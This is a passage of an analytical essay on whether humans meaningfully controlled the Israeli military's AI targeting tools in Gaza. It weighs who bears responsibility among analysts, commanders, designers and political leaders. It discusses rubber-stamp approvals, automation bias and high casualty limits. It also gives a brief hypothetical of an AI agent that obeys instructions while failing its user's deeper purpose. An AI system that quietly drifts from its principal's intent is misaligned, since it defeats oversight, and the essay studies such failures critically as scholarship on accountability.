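The evidence is strongest for the casualty limit because reporters saw military records and command changed the limit several times during the war. The Forward recounts a case from the New York Times investigation that comes close to repeating a strike under a different policy. In 2014 a senior commander of Palestinian Islamic Jihad escaped an assassination attempt after receiving a warning meant to protect civilians. In 2023 Israel attacked him again without a warning, killing him and 20 members of his extended family, including a baby. The comparison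 is imperfect because he may have become more important in those nine years, and officers may have learned from 2014 that a warning would let him escape.

In the first row about doubt, an analyst doubts a fact, such as whether a man belongs to Hamas. In the second, the doubt is whether he is a lawful target, even if everyone agrees that he is a Hamas policeman. If command's definition of an operative included policemen, learning that he was one would not have taken him off the list.

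The last row is hard to judge because no government ordered fewer strikes while keeping everything else the same. RUSI, writing almost nine months into the war, thought the rate of civilian deaths had fallen mainly because of international pressure. The air force had also used up many of the targets it had prepared, and one of the officers Abraham interviewed said the army wanted to save bombs for Lebanon. Saving bombs is a reason that concerns the whole campaign, so his account also suggests that the output responded to the aims layer.

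These results may exaggerate the difference between rules and individual judgment. A junior officer notices at once when a lower limit stops his unit from attacking, but he may never hear that a commander elsewhere cancelled a strike because the target seemed doubtful.

### Did the process follow command's rules?

One answer is that the process closely followed command's rules and hardly followed analysts' reasons. The argument is that strikes changed when command changed a rule, but not when an analyst learned a fact about a man that the rules treated as irrelevant.

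The rules reportedly affected where people died as well as how many. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the New York Times investigation, the October order let the army attack militants at home with their families, whereas it had previously attacked them only when they were alone outside. *NAZA*'s directors write in +972 Magazine that their film is about "orders, policies, and patterns of operation, not deviations from them".

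They report "virtually no acts of refusal or resistance" among intelligence personnel. That fits this answer, but it does not show that refusing would have been useless. Analysts who agreed with the rules had no reason to refuse, and if nobody refused, there was no test of whether a refusal could stop a strike.

Junior officers could also add people for their own reasons, and one put about 1,200 people under watch on his own initiative. No account has emerged of an officer removing a similar number of doubtful names from a list. If the testimony is right, officers could add names with little justification but could remove one only for a reason the rules recognised, such as the target having a woman's voice.

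The casualty limit came from command, but it is also unclear which other rules did. The IDF's written procedure required an independent examination of each target. If local commanders let analysts skip it, the process followed local practice, contrary to command's written procedure. This answer is therefore much better supported for the casualty limit than for the review of targets.

### RUSI's argument about misplaced purpose

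Command's rules may themselves have followed something else. If a landlord turns down the heating whenever the price of gas rises, the radiators follow the dial and, through it, the price. According to the second answer, the rules were like the dial, and the targeting process really followed a demand for as many strikes as possible.

RUSI makes a detailed case for this by describing what AI could do at each stage of targeting. Software could sift far more intelligence than people can and estimate the certainty of each identification. An analyst could then look for other evidence unless the certainty was close to 100 percent. Planners could see how many civilians each choice of weapon and location would endanger, and cancel the strike if every option was bad. After the strike, the army could compare the results with its predictions and correct the software.

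All of these uses would make targeting more careful. RUSI concludes that the IDF instead used AI to "expand and expedite its target cycle". It points to the number of strikes, reports of cursory checks, fixed casualty limits and the lack of any sign that the army was learning from its results. The same program could have served either purpose, depending largely on the score cut-off the army chose. A high cut-off reduces deaths from mistaken identity, while RUSI warns that a low one could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate.

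The Israeli military already wanted more targets before the war. According to RUSI's *Israel’s Targeting AI*, it created its targeting directorate because it had been running short of them, and gave it hundreds of soldiers and analysts to build up a stock in advance. In a 2021 book, the commander of Unit 8200 complained of a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets, a view that makes an analyst who spends an hour on a name part of the problem.

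During the war, an intelligence officer quoted by Ynet described constant pressure to provide targets "because we must dismantle Hamas, no matter the cost". Two other accounts link such pressure directly to the targets produced. B. said that officers lowered the score cut-off when they ran out of names, and the officer who added 1,200 people did so because the number of attacks had fallen. In both cases the army added people without having learned anything new about them.

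RUSI's commentary draws heavily on +972's reporting, whose facts it calls contentious, so it does not independently confirm these accounts. A more serious objection is that some rules prevented strikes. If command had cared only about volume, it would not have capped expected deaths at 500 a day, even for two days, or, from November, required special permission for more strikes.

RUSI also suggests that the IDF accepted very high levels of civilian harm to reduce the risk to its own soldiers, partly because the public wanted conscripts protected. This motive, like the demand for volume, would lead to a great many airstrikes. But an army trying to protect its infantry would want to know whether an anti-tank gunner was dead before its soldiers drove past his street. If Abraham's sources are right that the army stopped checking whether its strikes had killed junior militants, the demand for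 volume better explains how it treated them.

The demand for a large number of targets explains how people got onto the list better than it explains the casualty limits. Those limits rose and fell, and commanders lowered them while the bombing was still heavy.

### The IDF's answer

The IDF's position implies a third answer, that the process followed the judgment of analysts and commanders within the law. This answer depends on an analyst independently examining each target, an authorised officer approving it, and a commander weighing the particular strike before deciding.

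These premises all describe procedures. The answer also needs the premise that officers followed those procedures in the cases at issue, which the witnesses deny.

Nothing in the table outright refutes the IDF's account. Even a commander who exercises judgment will approve fewer strikes when his superiors lower the limit. He might have considered each target's value at a stage that A. and C. never saw, and strikes on senior commanders did go to people with the authority to weigh them. In units that spent hours on a name, an analyst's doubt could well have stopped a strike.

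The IDF could support its answer by publishing, with names removed, a sample of refusals based on an analyst's doubt or a target's low value rather than on the casualty limit.

Secrecy explains why the army has not published such a sample, but the theory of control also requires the army itself to be able to check that the system responds to moral reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say a system must do so "demonstrably and verifiably". If the army rarely compared its predictions with the number of dead, as officers told the New York Times, its own commanders could not have verified that their concern for civilians was affecting results as they intended.

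The third answer also overlaps with the second. The IDF lists "policy" among the considerations a commander weighs, along with operational, humanitarian and legal ones. If a commander approved a doubtful strike because his superiors wanted more strikes, he would have used his judgment, but the process would still have followed their demand.

### Scores and estimates as stand-ins

Unlike the first three answers, a fourth denies that the process followed anyone's reasons reasonably well. Command wanted to kill members of Hamas's military wing and to keep expected civilian deaths below a limit. But officers used a score to judge whether a man was a member, a phone's position to judge where he was, and a neighbourhood average to judge how many people were in the house. On this view, the process relied on these indicators and often failed to track what they were meant to measure.

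Human Rights Watch's criticism of the data behind four Israeli tools supports this. According to the Washington Post investigation in the NZ Herald, several officers had also long worried that machine learning hid underlying flaws while it sped up decisions.

When the army struck the Malaka family's house, its model would probably have predicted a handful of civilians there, but survivors counted 52 people. The estimate would have been the same if ten people had been sheltering in the house, as long as the phones in the neighbourhood had not changed. An officer could therefore have obeyed a limit of 20 and still approved a strike that command would have forbidden under its own rule if it had known how many people were inside.

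About six months before the New York Times described the phone model, RUSI wrote that it saw no reason to doubt the IDF's casualty estimates, given how sophisticated Israeli intelligence was. The army could indeed produce good estimates when it listened to a house or watched it with a drone, but it reportedly lacked the time or the inclination to do so for most junior targets.

A poor stand-in can also be quite informative. If, for illustration, 30,000 of 550,000 men were militants, a man chosen at random would have about a 5.5 percent chance of being one. If nine in ten people on Lavender's list were militants, a man on it would be about 16 times as likely to be one. The process would then have followed membership fairly well for the list as a whole, but one in ten people on it would still have been wrongly identified as militants.

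A stronger objection is that command may have known about the errors and accepted them, in which case the process did not go against its wishes by making them. Sylvia, who also wrote the RUSI commentary, lists "a high tolerance for model error" among the concerns critics have raised about the Israeli tools. RUSI says one might assume either that the army did not regard the civilian deaths as errors or that it was indifferent to them.

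An example from Baum and colleagues helps distinguish a frustrated wish from indifference. A professor lets an AI agent manage her correspondence. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a full diary, but over a week it turns away mostly students, whom she is committed to supervising. The agent has followed her instructions but failed her deeper purpose. Baum and colleagues think she can still control it by setting conditions in advance, provided she inspects what it did and revises those conditions.

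If the professor reads the log and changes her instructions, the refusals were a mistake by her own standards. If her colleagues keep telling her about the students and she never looks, it becomes harder to believe that the agent is thwarting her. Israeli command was closer to the second case, since American warnings about the phone model changed little for at least several weeks.

The fourth answer is therefore right that the process followed the facts about individuals badly, but it understates command's responsibility if it implies that the fault lay with the software and not with command. For junior militants in the first weeks, the evidence best supports a combination of the first two answers. Command's limit determined which strikes could go ahead, and the demand for more targets helped determine whose names officers considered. For senior commanders, whom higher-ranking officers considered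 one at a time, the IDF's answer is more plausible.

### When a process faithfully carries out bad reasons

A targeting process that makes no mistakes is a harder test for a theory of control than one that bombs the wrong house, which almost any theory can fault. Suppose every man on the list belongs to Hamas's military wing, each is at home when the bomb falls, and every casualty estimate is correct. Suppose also that commanders permit 20 civilian deaths for any junior militant, and officers follow this policy exactly, even when the target is an idle guard whose depot no longer exists.

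If tracking concerns motivating reasons, the considerations people act on, then commanders have excellent control of this process. Better software would increase their control even if more families died as a result. One merit of this reading is that commanders could not plead loss of control when the process did what they had ordered. But meaningful human control in this sense would not by itself protect civilians. A treaty that required such control would permit the process, and only other rules, such as proportionality, would forbid it.

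Veluwenkamp also points out that even an addict acts on her motives, so defenders of this reading cannot rely on the theories of responsibility that first made reason-responsiveness attractive. They might instead argue that a government needs its army to carry out its decisions, good or bad, and that this kind of control is valuable even when a government misuses it.

If tracking concerns normative reasons, the facts that really count for or against an act, then the error-free process fails to track them. The lives of the guard's family count heavily against the strike, but they made no difference to it. The fault lies in how command valued those lives, so perfect data would not correct it.

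A commander who gets exactly the strikes she ordered therefore seems to lack control of them, which sounds like an excuse. Veluwenkamp avoids excusing her by letting the tracing condition alone settle who is responsible. The comparison with the addict also suggests a reply, because the commander can respond to the reasons for sparing the family but does not, whereas the addict is unable to respond to the reasons for stopping.

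Fischer and Ravizza's standard for whether a process responds to reasons can give different results at different levels. If an officer applied the limit mechanically, neither the guard's uselessness nor a rise from two expected deaths to 19 could have stopped the strike. But command lowered its limits as well as raising them, so it could evidently respond to something. If it was moved by concern for civilians, it had the capacity that the addict lacks and failed to use it fully. If it was moved only by American complaints, the evidence for that capacity is weaker, because command was responding to an ally rather than to the danger to people in the houses.

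Some philosophers would deny that the family's lives are a reason for a commander who does not care about them, because they hold that all normative reasons depend on a person's motives. Veluwenkamp notes that many of them appeal to the motives a person would have under ideal conditions, and a designer would then have to track those motives instead of the actual ones. Those who appeal only to actual motives have to accept that a sufficiently callous commander has no reason to spare anyone. The dispute matters less for an army that says it accepts humanitarian law, since it has committed itself to giving those lives weight.

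The normative reading is better for judging a targeting process, because families need protection from bad orders as well as bad data. But to know whose orders they were, one still has to find out what motivated people.

### When reasons do not settle the answer

The normative reading assumes there is a fact about what the reasons require. Kozlovski argues that often there is none. Reasons can rule out some options and leave several others, none better than the rest but not equally good either. He calls this reasons underdetermination.

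Such options are not equal, because a small improvement to one may not settle the choice. If two careers were exactly equal in value, a slightly higher salary in one would make it the better choice. But someone torn between the law and the clarinet would usually still be torn if one paid slightly more. A commander unsure whether a strike justified eight civilian deaths could likewise learn that the number was seven and be no surer.

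One cause is the lack of a common unit for lives and military advantage. Kozlovski says justice has no unit either, but he insists that we can still compare two immigration policies. One that rejects applicants because of their names is plainly less just than one with fair quotas. Likewise, we can see without a common unit that killing 300 people to get one idle guard would be excessive.

Kozlovski examines three proposals for what a system should track and finds that none deals with the problem:

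- Veluwenkamp's proposal is to track only normative reasons, but these are often the very reasons that fail to settle the choice.
- Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose explicit moral boundaries on what a system may do and which reasons it considers. This removes some options, but the reasons can still fail to choose between those that remain.
- Mecacci and Santoni de Sio rank reasons from proximal to distal. If the ranking gave each reason a numerical weight, it could always produce an answer, but only by inventing a unit of measurement that may not correspond to anything.

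Kozlovski illustrates the last mistake with a mutiny. Soldiers rebel over unpaid wages and bad conditions, and their commanding officer has to choose between negotiation and punishment. A program could assign weights to justice, deterrence and reconciliation and calculate the best response. Kozlovski thinks this is absurd, because the officer's difficulty doesn't come from a lack of information or computing power. A casualty limit has a similar fault. A limit of 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant is precise, but its precision doesn't show that it is right.

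Underdetermination is a limited defence, though a commander could use it to excuse almost any strike by saying that reasonable people disagree. Suppose, using invented figures, that killing the anti-tank gunner who is due to ambush a column at dawn plainly justifies up to four civilian deaths and plainly does not justify more than 15. Suppose also that even two deaths are too many for killing the idle guard.

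| Target | Plainly acceptable | Reasons do not settle it | Plainly excessive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunner | 0 to 4 deaths | 5 to 15 | 16 or more |
| Idle guard | 0 | 1 | 2 or more |

If officers expect 14 deaths, two conscientious commanders could disagree about whether to strike the gunner, but neither could approve the strike on the guard. An officer has to consider a target's value before he can know that a strike falls in the middle column. An officer who only compared 14 with 20 never made that judgment, so he cannot defend the strike by saying the judgment was difficult.

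The change-one-reason test should therefore not require a different output for every change in the reasons. A process that follows the right reasons can give the same output when the expected deaths from killing the gunner rise from seven to eight, but its output must change if they rise to 40 or if the target is the guard instead of the gunner.

Kozlovski describes two ways of choosing when reasons don't settle the matter. The first treats the problem as vagueness and picks a sharper definition, as one might settle who counts as bald by fixing a number of hairs. A casualty limit could define "excessive" in this way. Command could reasonably set the limit anywhere from four to 15 for the gunner, but only at zero or one for the guard, so no single number suits both men.

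The second way comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who thinks that a person can create a new reason to choose an option by committing herself to it. Someone who commits herself to becoming a clarinettist helps to decide who she is. This idea is attractive for careers, but a commander who commits himself to accepting 15 deaths is deciding for 15 other people. A commitment to restraint is easier to defend, because an army that accepts fewer civilian deaths than the law allows bears much of the burden itself.

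Some theorists suggest that software should make no recommendation when reasons do not settle the answer. Kozlovski replies that this could make a system much less useful if such cases are common. In targeting, the software could still show a commander the evidence, but the commander would have to decide whether the strike justified the deaths. That would take time, which an army trying to maximise its strikes would see as a serious drawback. The November order imposed some of this delay on strikes above its limit of ten expected civilian deaths, but an officer could still approve a strike on the idle guard if he expected it to kill nine civilians.

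## Whether approval amounted to meaningful control

The IDF's defence rests largely on approvals like the one an officer would have given for a strike on the idle guard. In *When Algorithms Decide Who is a Target*, Kozlovski (2024) asks whether such approvals amount to meaningful control, using a test from Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini instead of tracking and tracing. They hold that humans control a weapon only if they keep three roles. Humans must be able to stop the weapon before it does something unlawful, someone must be answerable for what it does, and people must bring their own moral judgement to the decision.

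Kozlovski argues that rubber-stamping and the program's opacity made human involvement "virtually irrelevant" in practice, even though the program only recommended targets and formally left the decisions to people. He relies on Abraham's reporting, but says that even if it is wrong, it illustrates how armies may soon use such systems.

The testimony about checks for a male voice supports him on the first role, because an analyst who checked nothing else could not stop a mistaken strike on a man. Answerability is harder to judge. If analysts approved names as instructed, the blame seems to pass to the officers who instructed them. Kozlovski doubts that it rests with those officers, citing Elke Schwarz's view that automation bias removes people's sense of responsibility for what a computer produces. But feeling less responsible does not make anyone less responsible, and the officers were not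 looking at a rating when they decided how much checking to require. The tracing condition offers a way to trace the blame, based on what each person understood, or could have understood, about the system's effects and about others' right to blame them.

### The analyst

B. knew that Lavender made mistakes, what caused many of them, and that a bomb would follow. Another of Abraham's sources said that "mistakes were treated statistically". These officers knew that some of the names were wrong, but not which ones. An analyst who could not be sure that the machine was right about a man went ahead because he knew it was right often enough.

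The analysts had much less power to change anything. The sources said that they were essentially asked to treat Lavender's output on a man as an order. An analyst might have rejected a name or taken longer to review it, at some risk to his standing, but he could not require his colleagues to do the same.

It is less clear whether analysts saw the deaths as their responsibility. "The machine did it coldly," B. said. "And that made it easier." The officer who put 1,200 people under watch in a day called it a serious decision only in retrospect. Neither remark excuses the speaker, because the tracing condition requires that a person was in a position to understand his responsibility, not that he felt it at the time.

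Ben Daniel (2026), in *Why ‘NAZA’ terrifies Israel's liberal elite*, puts the main blame on these highly educated soldiers. Their education does count against them, because it made it easier for them to understand what they were part of. But the analyst does not seem to be the main culprit, since an analyst who refused a name could have saved one household, while an officer who insisted on a second source could have changed the review of thousands of names.

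### The officer who approved the strike

An approving officer could know less than the analyst about the target but more about the target's family. He could see how many civilians the strike was expected to kill. But reports to senior commanders reportedly did not separate the software's findings from people's, so he may have believed that a person had established that the target was a militant. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in Geneva, describes someone in this position as applying the law to a picture of the situation that he cannot test.

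The officer could also have asked where the identification came from. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) points out that commanders have a legal duty to seek information that is reasonably available to them, so an officer who never asked cannot defend himself simply by saying that nobody told him. The paper also quotes a description of some on-duty commanders as "more trigger happy than others". Some of the testimony cited alongside it comes from an officer who planned strikes only until 2021, so the description may not apply to this war. If it does, officers with similar files reached different decisions, so each decision was partly the officer's own.

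The strike that killed Ibrahim Biari in October 2023 shows how much an approving officer could know. According to Scharf and Bazzy, the military used an experimental AI tool to analyse intercepted calls and estimate his location. Officers then approved the strike despite internal warnings that being certain of killing him would mean destroying several apartment buildings. *The alibi of AI* (Downey, 2025) reports that the dead included 69 children. The reliance on AI seems to complicate accountability very little here, though Scharf and Bazzy think it does complicate it. The software helped to locate Biari, but people knew what the bombs would do to the buildings, and officers still approved the strike.

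### The commanders who set the rules

The officers who approved the sweeping use of Lavender had reportedly learned from the army's own check that about one name in ten was wrong. From November, those responsible for the casualty estimates heard American warnings about the phone model. Command could raise or lower the casualty limit, require a second source or forbid strikes on homes, and it changed the limit several times. The identities of most of these people are unknown.

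The IDF maintains that its rules were lawful, and Israel blames Hamas for sheltering among civilians. A commander can believe both and still understand that a bereaved family may hold him responsible for a rule that put 20 lives at risk for one junior militant. Responsibility for the casualty limit, at least, can be traced more clearly to commanders than to anyone else. It is still disputed whether someone who only writes rules controls the strikes made under them.

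Wood (2026) argues that rules can be enough for control, even over a weapon that selects its own targets. A weapon carrying a single grenade cannot bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. The user can also fix the time and place, require several sensors to agree, or set a confidence level the weapon must reach before firing. Each restriction narrows what can happen, so the weapon more closely "extends" its user's will. In one of Wood's examples, a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in a single grid square with a weapon that may mistake bulldozers for tanks. He sends it at night to reduce the risk. If it hits a bulldozer anyway, Wood says, the soldier was still in control because he knew the risk and accepted it.

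Wood is much more critical of decision-support systems, which he calls typical "will-offloading" systems. He argues that the recommendation arrives first and influences everything its user thinks afterwards, and that people who keep deferring to it stop making moral choices. He considers the objection that an officer who sets the parameters of such a program is doing the same thing as the soldier with the anti-tank weapon. He replies that the soldier has to think through the whole engagement before launching anything, whereas decision support involves people only after the program has produced its answer.

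This describes B. well, but not the commanders who set a limit before any particular name came up. The same process can replace an analyst's judgement while carrying out a commander's, so it makes sense to apply Wood's standard to the commanders' rules, though he would resist the comparison. He requires users to understand a system well enough to reasonably foresee its results, and to restrict its use accordingly.

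The casualty limit gave an exact number but left almost everything else loosely defined. Wood's soldier chose one square and one night, whereas the October order covered militants of every rank, across Gaza, for weeks. Over a hundred strikes, a limit of 20 per strike permits anywhere from zero to 2,000 expected civilian deaths.

Some of command's rules narrowed the possibilities, including the special permission required for strikes near schools, the two-day cap on expected deaths and the stricter limits of November. The army reportedly relaxed others, such as the pre-war rule requiring two human sources, which worked much like Wood's requirement that several sensors agree. A score cut-off is a confidence level of the kind Wood recommends, but it restricts very little if officers lower it whenever they run out of names. Wood's soldier keeps his weapon away from bulldozers, but the army reportedly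 waited until men had joined their families before striking them.

Command also did little to find out what its limits achieved. Wood does not ask anyone to watch a weapon during an attack, which may be reasonable for a single launch. But after several thousand strikes, the obvious way to predict the next strike's results is to study the earlier ones, which the military reportedly seldom did. It had few results to study in the first days, but many by the time of the strike on the Malaka family's house in mid-November.

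Wood would probably still say that command was in control but negligent, like the person in his example who fires blindly into the air. On this view the commanders remain responsible, but they lack the close control over results that his better examples describe. Wood also assumes that everyone is trying in good faith to obey the law, so we can't use his argument to determine whether these commanders were.

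### The designers and their suppliers

The designers' own public remarks are some of the best evidence about them. Downey quotes a Colonel Yoav, apparently the head of AI at Unit 8200 who spoke in Tel Aviv before the war. "Our platforms go crazy with a lot of edge cases during wartime," Yoav said of the fighting in 2021. An edge case is an input at the limits of what a system can handle. He said his people had updated their systems 150 times in 10 days.

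The designers knew that war disrupted their programs, and they could update them about 15 times a day. Downey thinks they treated unusual cases as a threat to smooth operation when they should have stopped to examine them. The updates might equally have been conscientious repairs. Yoav said standards stayed high, and outsiders do not know what the updates changed. Either way, the designers would struggle to argue that the system was beyond their control once the fighting began.

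Human Rights Watch says that armies must establish how a system behaves before they field it, and cannot do so by trying out versions on real people. Some Israeli officers saw the fighting as an opportunity to improve their technology. According to +972 Magazine's essay on human agency, Brigadier General Yael Grossman, who commanded the army's Lotem unit, told a technology audience in Tel Aviv in February 2024 that "friction creates data".

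Kozlovski writes that if even the designers cannot explain why Lavender gave a man a high rating, it may be impossible to hold anybody involved morally responsible. But responsibility does not usually require that much knowledge. A company that sells a drug knowing that it poisons one patient in ten is responsible for the poisonings, even if its chemists cannot explain why those patients fell ill. To be responsible, Lavender's designers needed to know roughly how often it was wrong and what the army would do with its list.

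People lower in the chain may have lacked the second kind of knowledge. A data scientist who labelled civil defence workers as Hamas operatives could have expected analysts to spend hours on each name. The commander of Unit 8200 had less excuse, because in his 2021 book he complained about the human "bottleneck", which shows that he had considered the technology and the shortened human role together. He therefore comes closer than the data scientist to having both kinds of knowledge that tracing requires.

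The +972 essay extends the list to civilian technology companies. The New York Times reported in March 2024 that the army was using a Google image tool to identify people in Gaza, and a Google engineer, Cheyne Anderson, objected that such systems "are trained on family photographs". Matt Mahmoudi, a researcher at Amnesty International, said that companies in this supply chain risk being found guilty of aiding and abetting serious crimes. The essay does not show that Google's tool supplied data to Lavender. The maker of a program for sorting holiday pictures could not ordinarily foresee its use in a war, but it can no longer say it had no way of knowing after a newspaper has reported that use.

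### Political leaders

Ministers may never have heard Lavender's error rate, but they knew the scale of the bombing. According to Kingsley, they sometimes approved strikes that endangered more than 100 civilians. In those cases a politician knew the expected effect of a particular attack and could have forbidden it. For the thousands of strikes on junior militants, leaders could change only the pressure for more strikes. Netanyahu increased that pressure, if the account of the cabinet meeting on 9 October is accurate.

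The +972 essay also cites politicians who called for the whole strip to be "flattened". Their speeches are evidence of what they wanted, but an officer may have chosen a target without considering those speeches.

In November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Netanyahu and Yoav Gallant, his defence minister when the war began, over alleged war crimes and crimes against humanity. Israel rejects the charges. A warrant requires reasonable grounds to believe that a suspect committed a crime, a much lower standard than conviction requires. A political leader can also be responsible for crimes in a war without understanding how the targeting software worked.

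### Does blaming the machine hide human choices?

The headline of Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026) ends with "AI Picks Who Dies". These words seem critical of the Israeli army, but they don't mention any officer.

Downey argues that AI gives armies an alibi. If a strike kills the wrong people, officers can blame a miscalculation, and if critics complain that killing has become automatic, the army can point to the human who approved it. He thinks human approval was always likely to fail as a safeguard. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth found that radar operators' attention deteriorated the longer they kept watch, and an army can expect the same of people given a long, repetitive checking task.

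Downey also quotes an IDF statement of 2 November 2023 that described the Gospel's goal as "a complete match" between its recommendation and a human's identification. That could happen because the program had become as good as a careful analyst or because analysts had stopped disagreeing with it, and the number of matches would be the same either way.

Yet Downey says AI has an "agentic force" that brings threats into being, and he describes its human operators as complicit but not necessarily liable. Taken literally, this gives officers the excuse he wants to deny them. The +972 essay avoids this problem. The experts interviewed for it attribute the killing to deliberate human decisions, and Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch said that both the technology and how people used it were problems. Brian Merchant, a technology reporter, went further, saying, "The problem isn't with the AI." In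 his view, AI gave the army a rationale for violence it already wanted.

The essay is right about the largest choices, because even with a list drawn up by hand, people could have raised the casualty limit, reduced the checks and struck men at home. But Merchant's remark goes too far, because a handmade list would have grown more slowly, and a careless check does more damage when there are 37,000 names to approve. The IDF's denial that AI ever selected a target independently is also awkward for the army, because if it is true, people selected every target, including every man they wrongly took for a militant.

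### What Human Rights Watch wants armies to do

Human Rights Watch fears that decisions can become automatic in practice even when a person formally makes them, and gives Lavender as an example. In June 2026 it asked states to stop using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" until they have safeguards. The safeguards would have to ensure that decisions to use force are always "deliberative and informed", that systems work at a speed and scale their users can cope with, and that the public learns what role AI plays.

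The IDF could reply that it already complies, because it says that neither Lavender nor the Gospel is ever the sole basis for a target. The demand therefore needs a stricter definition of "basis". If an analyst confirms only that a voice is male, the system's rating is the basis for the decision, regardless of the written procedure. The Jerusalem Post has also presented the army's software as a way to assess and reduce collateral damage, and a moratorium broad enough to cover such uses could leave planners with worse estimates.

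The briefing also states that an army should not be able to create time pressure and then use it as an excuse for skipping precautions. Hamas's attack on 7 October created real urgency for Israel, but it did not oblige the army to bomb thousands of low-ranking men at home within weeks, so the army's haste in checking those names was largely its own choice.

These demands would have done more to improve B.'s job than to improve the order he worked under. An officer with good information and enough time could still apply a casualty limit of 20 to the idle guard. Human Rights Watch partly anticipates this problem by asking states to explain in their military doctrine how they will keep the standard of civilian protection from falling, but it does not say what that standard should require of a casualty limit.

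### Criminal responsibility

An analyst who approves a shopkeeper as a target in the honest belief that he is a militant has made a mistake of fact. International criminal law usually punishes people only if they intended a crime or knew that it would happen, so everyone in a long chain of decisions may escape punishment. Scharf and Bazzy propose that courts close this gap by adapting two existing doctrines, without a new treaty.

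Under command responsibility, commanders are liable if they knew or should have known about their subordinates' crimes and did not prevent or punish them. Scharf and Bazzy would treat targeting software as a "digital subordinate". Its commander would have to ensure that it was properly designed and tested, just as a soldier must be trained, and be able to monitor it and shut it down. Since punishing a program would serve no purpose, discipline would apply to the people responsible for it. Developers, procurement officers and operators could also count as commanders of the parts they influence.

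Scharf and Bazzy's other proposal concerns accessories, people who help others commit a crime. It is modeled on the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese rebel whom the International Criminal Court convicted in 2014 over an attack on the village of Bogoro. Katanga supplied weapons and support, knowing what the attackers were likely to do, but did not carry out the crimes himself. Scharf and Bazzy would call the software a "digital co-perpetrator" and convict people who knowingly relied on it in ways that made unlawful strikes more likely. They reject strict liability, which would punish people regardless of what they knew or intended, because they consider it unsuited to crimes this grave.

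The proposal to treat Lavender as a subordinate best fits the commanders who reportedly approved its use after learning its error rate. But those commanders already had human subordinates, so if analysts' unchecked approvals led to war crimes, prosecutors could charge a commander who had allowed those approvals under the ordinary doctrine of command responsibility. The new label matters more for developers and procurement officers, but it fits them poorly because command responsibility depends on a superior's power to stop or punish the people under him.

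The Katanga case also gives Scharf and Bazzy less support than they want. Katanga knew what his help was for, but Scharf and Bazzy would extend liability to people who only "should have known" that they were helping to bypass legal safeguards. The rule they rely on concerns help given to a group with a common purpose. Software has no purposes, so a prosecutor would still have to find a group of people who shared a criminal purpose.

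Proof would be difficult under any doctrine because, as Scharf and Bazzy warn, a program may have changed since the strike under investigation. At the rate Yoav described for 2021, it would be updated about a hundred times in the week after it put a man on the list. Unless the army had kept the earlier version, no court could establish why he was listed.

### Approved, controlled, and controlled well enough

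Much of the argument about Gaza conflates three claims that need different evidence. The first is that a human approved each strike. The IDF's procedures require this, Human Rights Watch accepts that people made the decisions to attack, and the +972 essay states that Israel was not relying on fully autonomous weapons. B. belittles his own part as a stamp of approval, but his account still confirms that he gave approval. Records of who signed for each strike would settle any remaining doubt, but they would not show what that person did before signing.

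To show that humans were in control, we need evidence that their decisions could have changed the result. That evidence is fairly strong for commanders, because strikes changed when the casualty limit did, though commanders had less control over how many people died. For analysts, the evidence varies by unit. Where they checked only for a male voice, it suggests they had almost no control over whether the right man was on the list. We would learn more about analysts' control from how many targets they rejected because they doubted the identification than from how many they approved.

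Whether the control was morally adequate depends on what the people who had it were willing to do. The evidence against them is the limit of 20 civilian deaths for militants of any rank, the preference for striking men at home, and the checks that the army could have made but reportedly skipped. The army also refused some strikes and later tightened its limits, which counts in its favour. More accurate software or another required signature would not settle the question. To defend its treatment of junior militants, the army would have to show that killing them was worth the deaths it expected among their families and neighbours.
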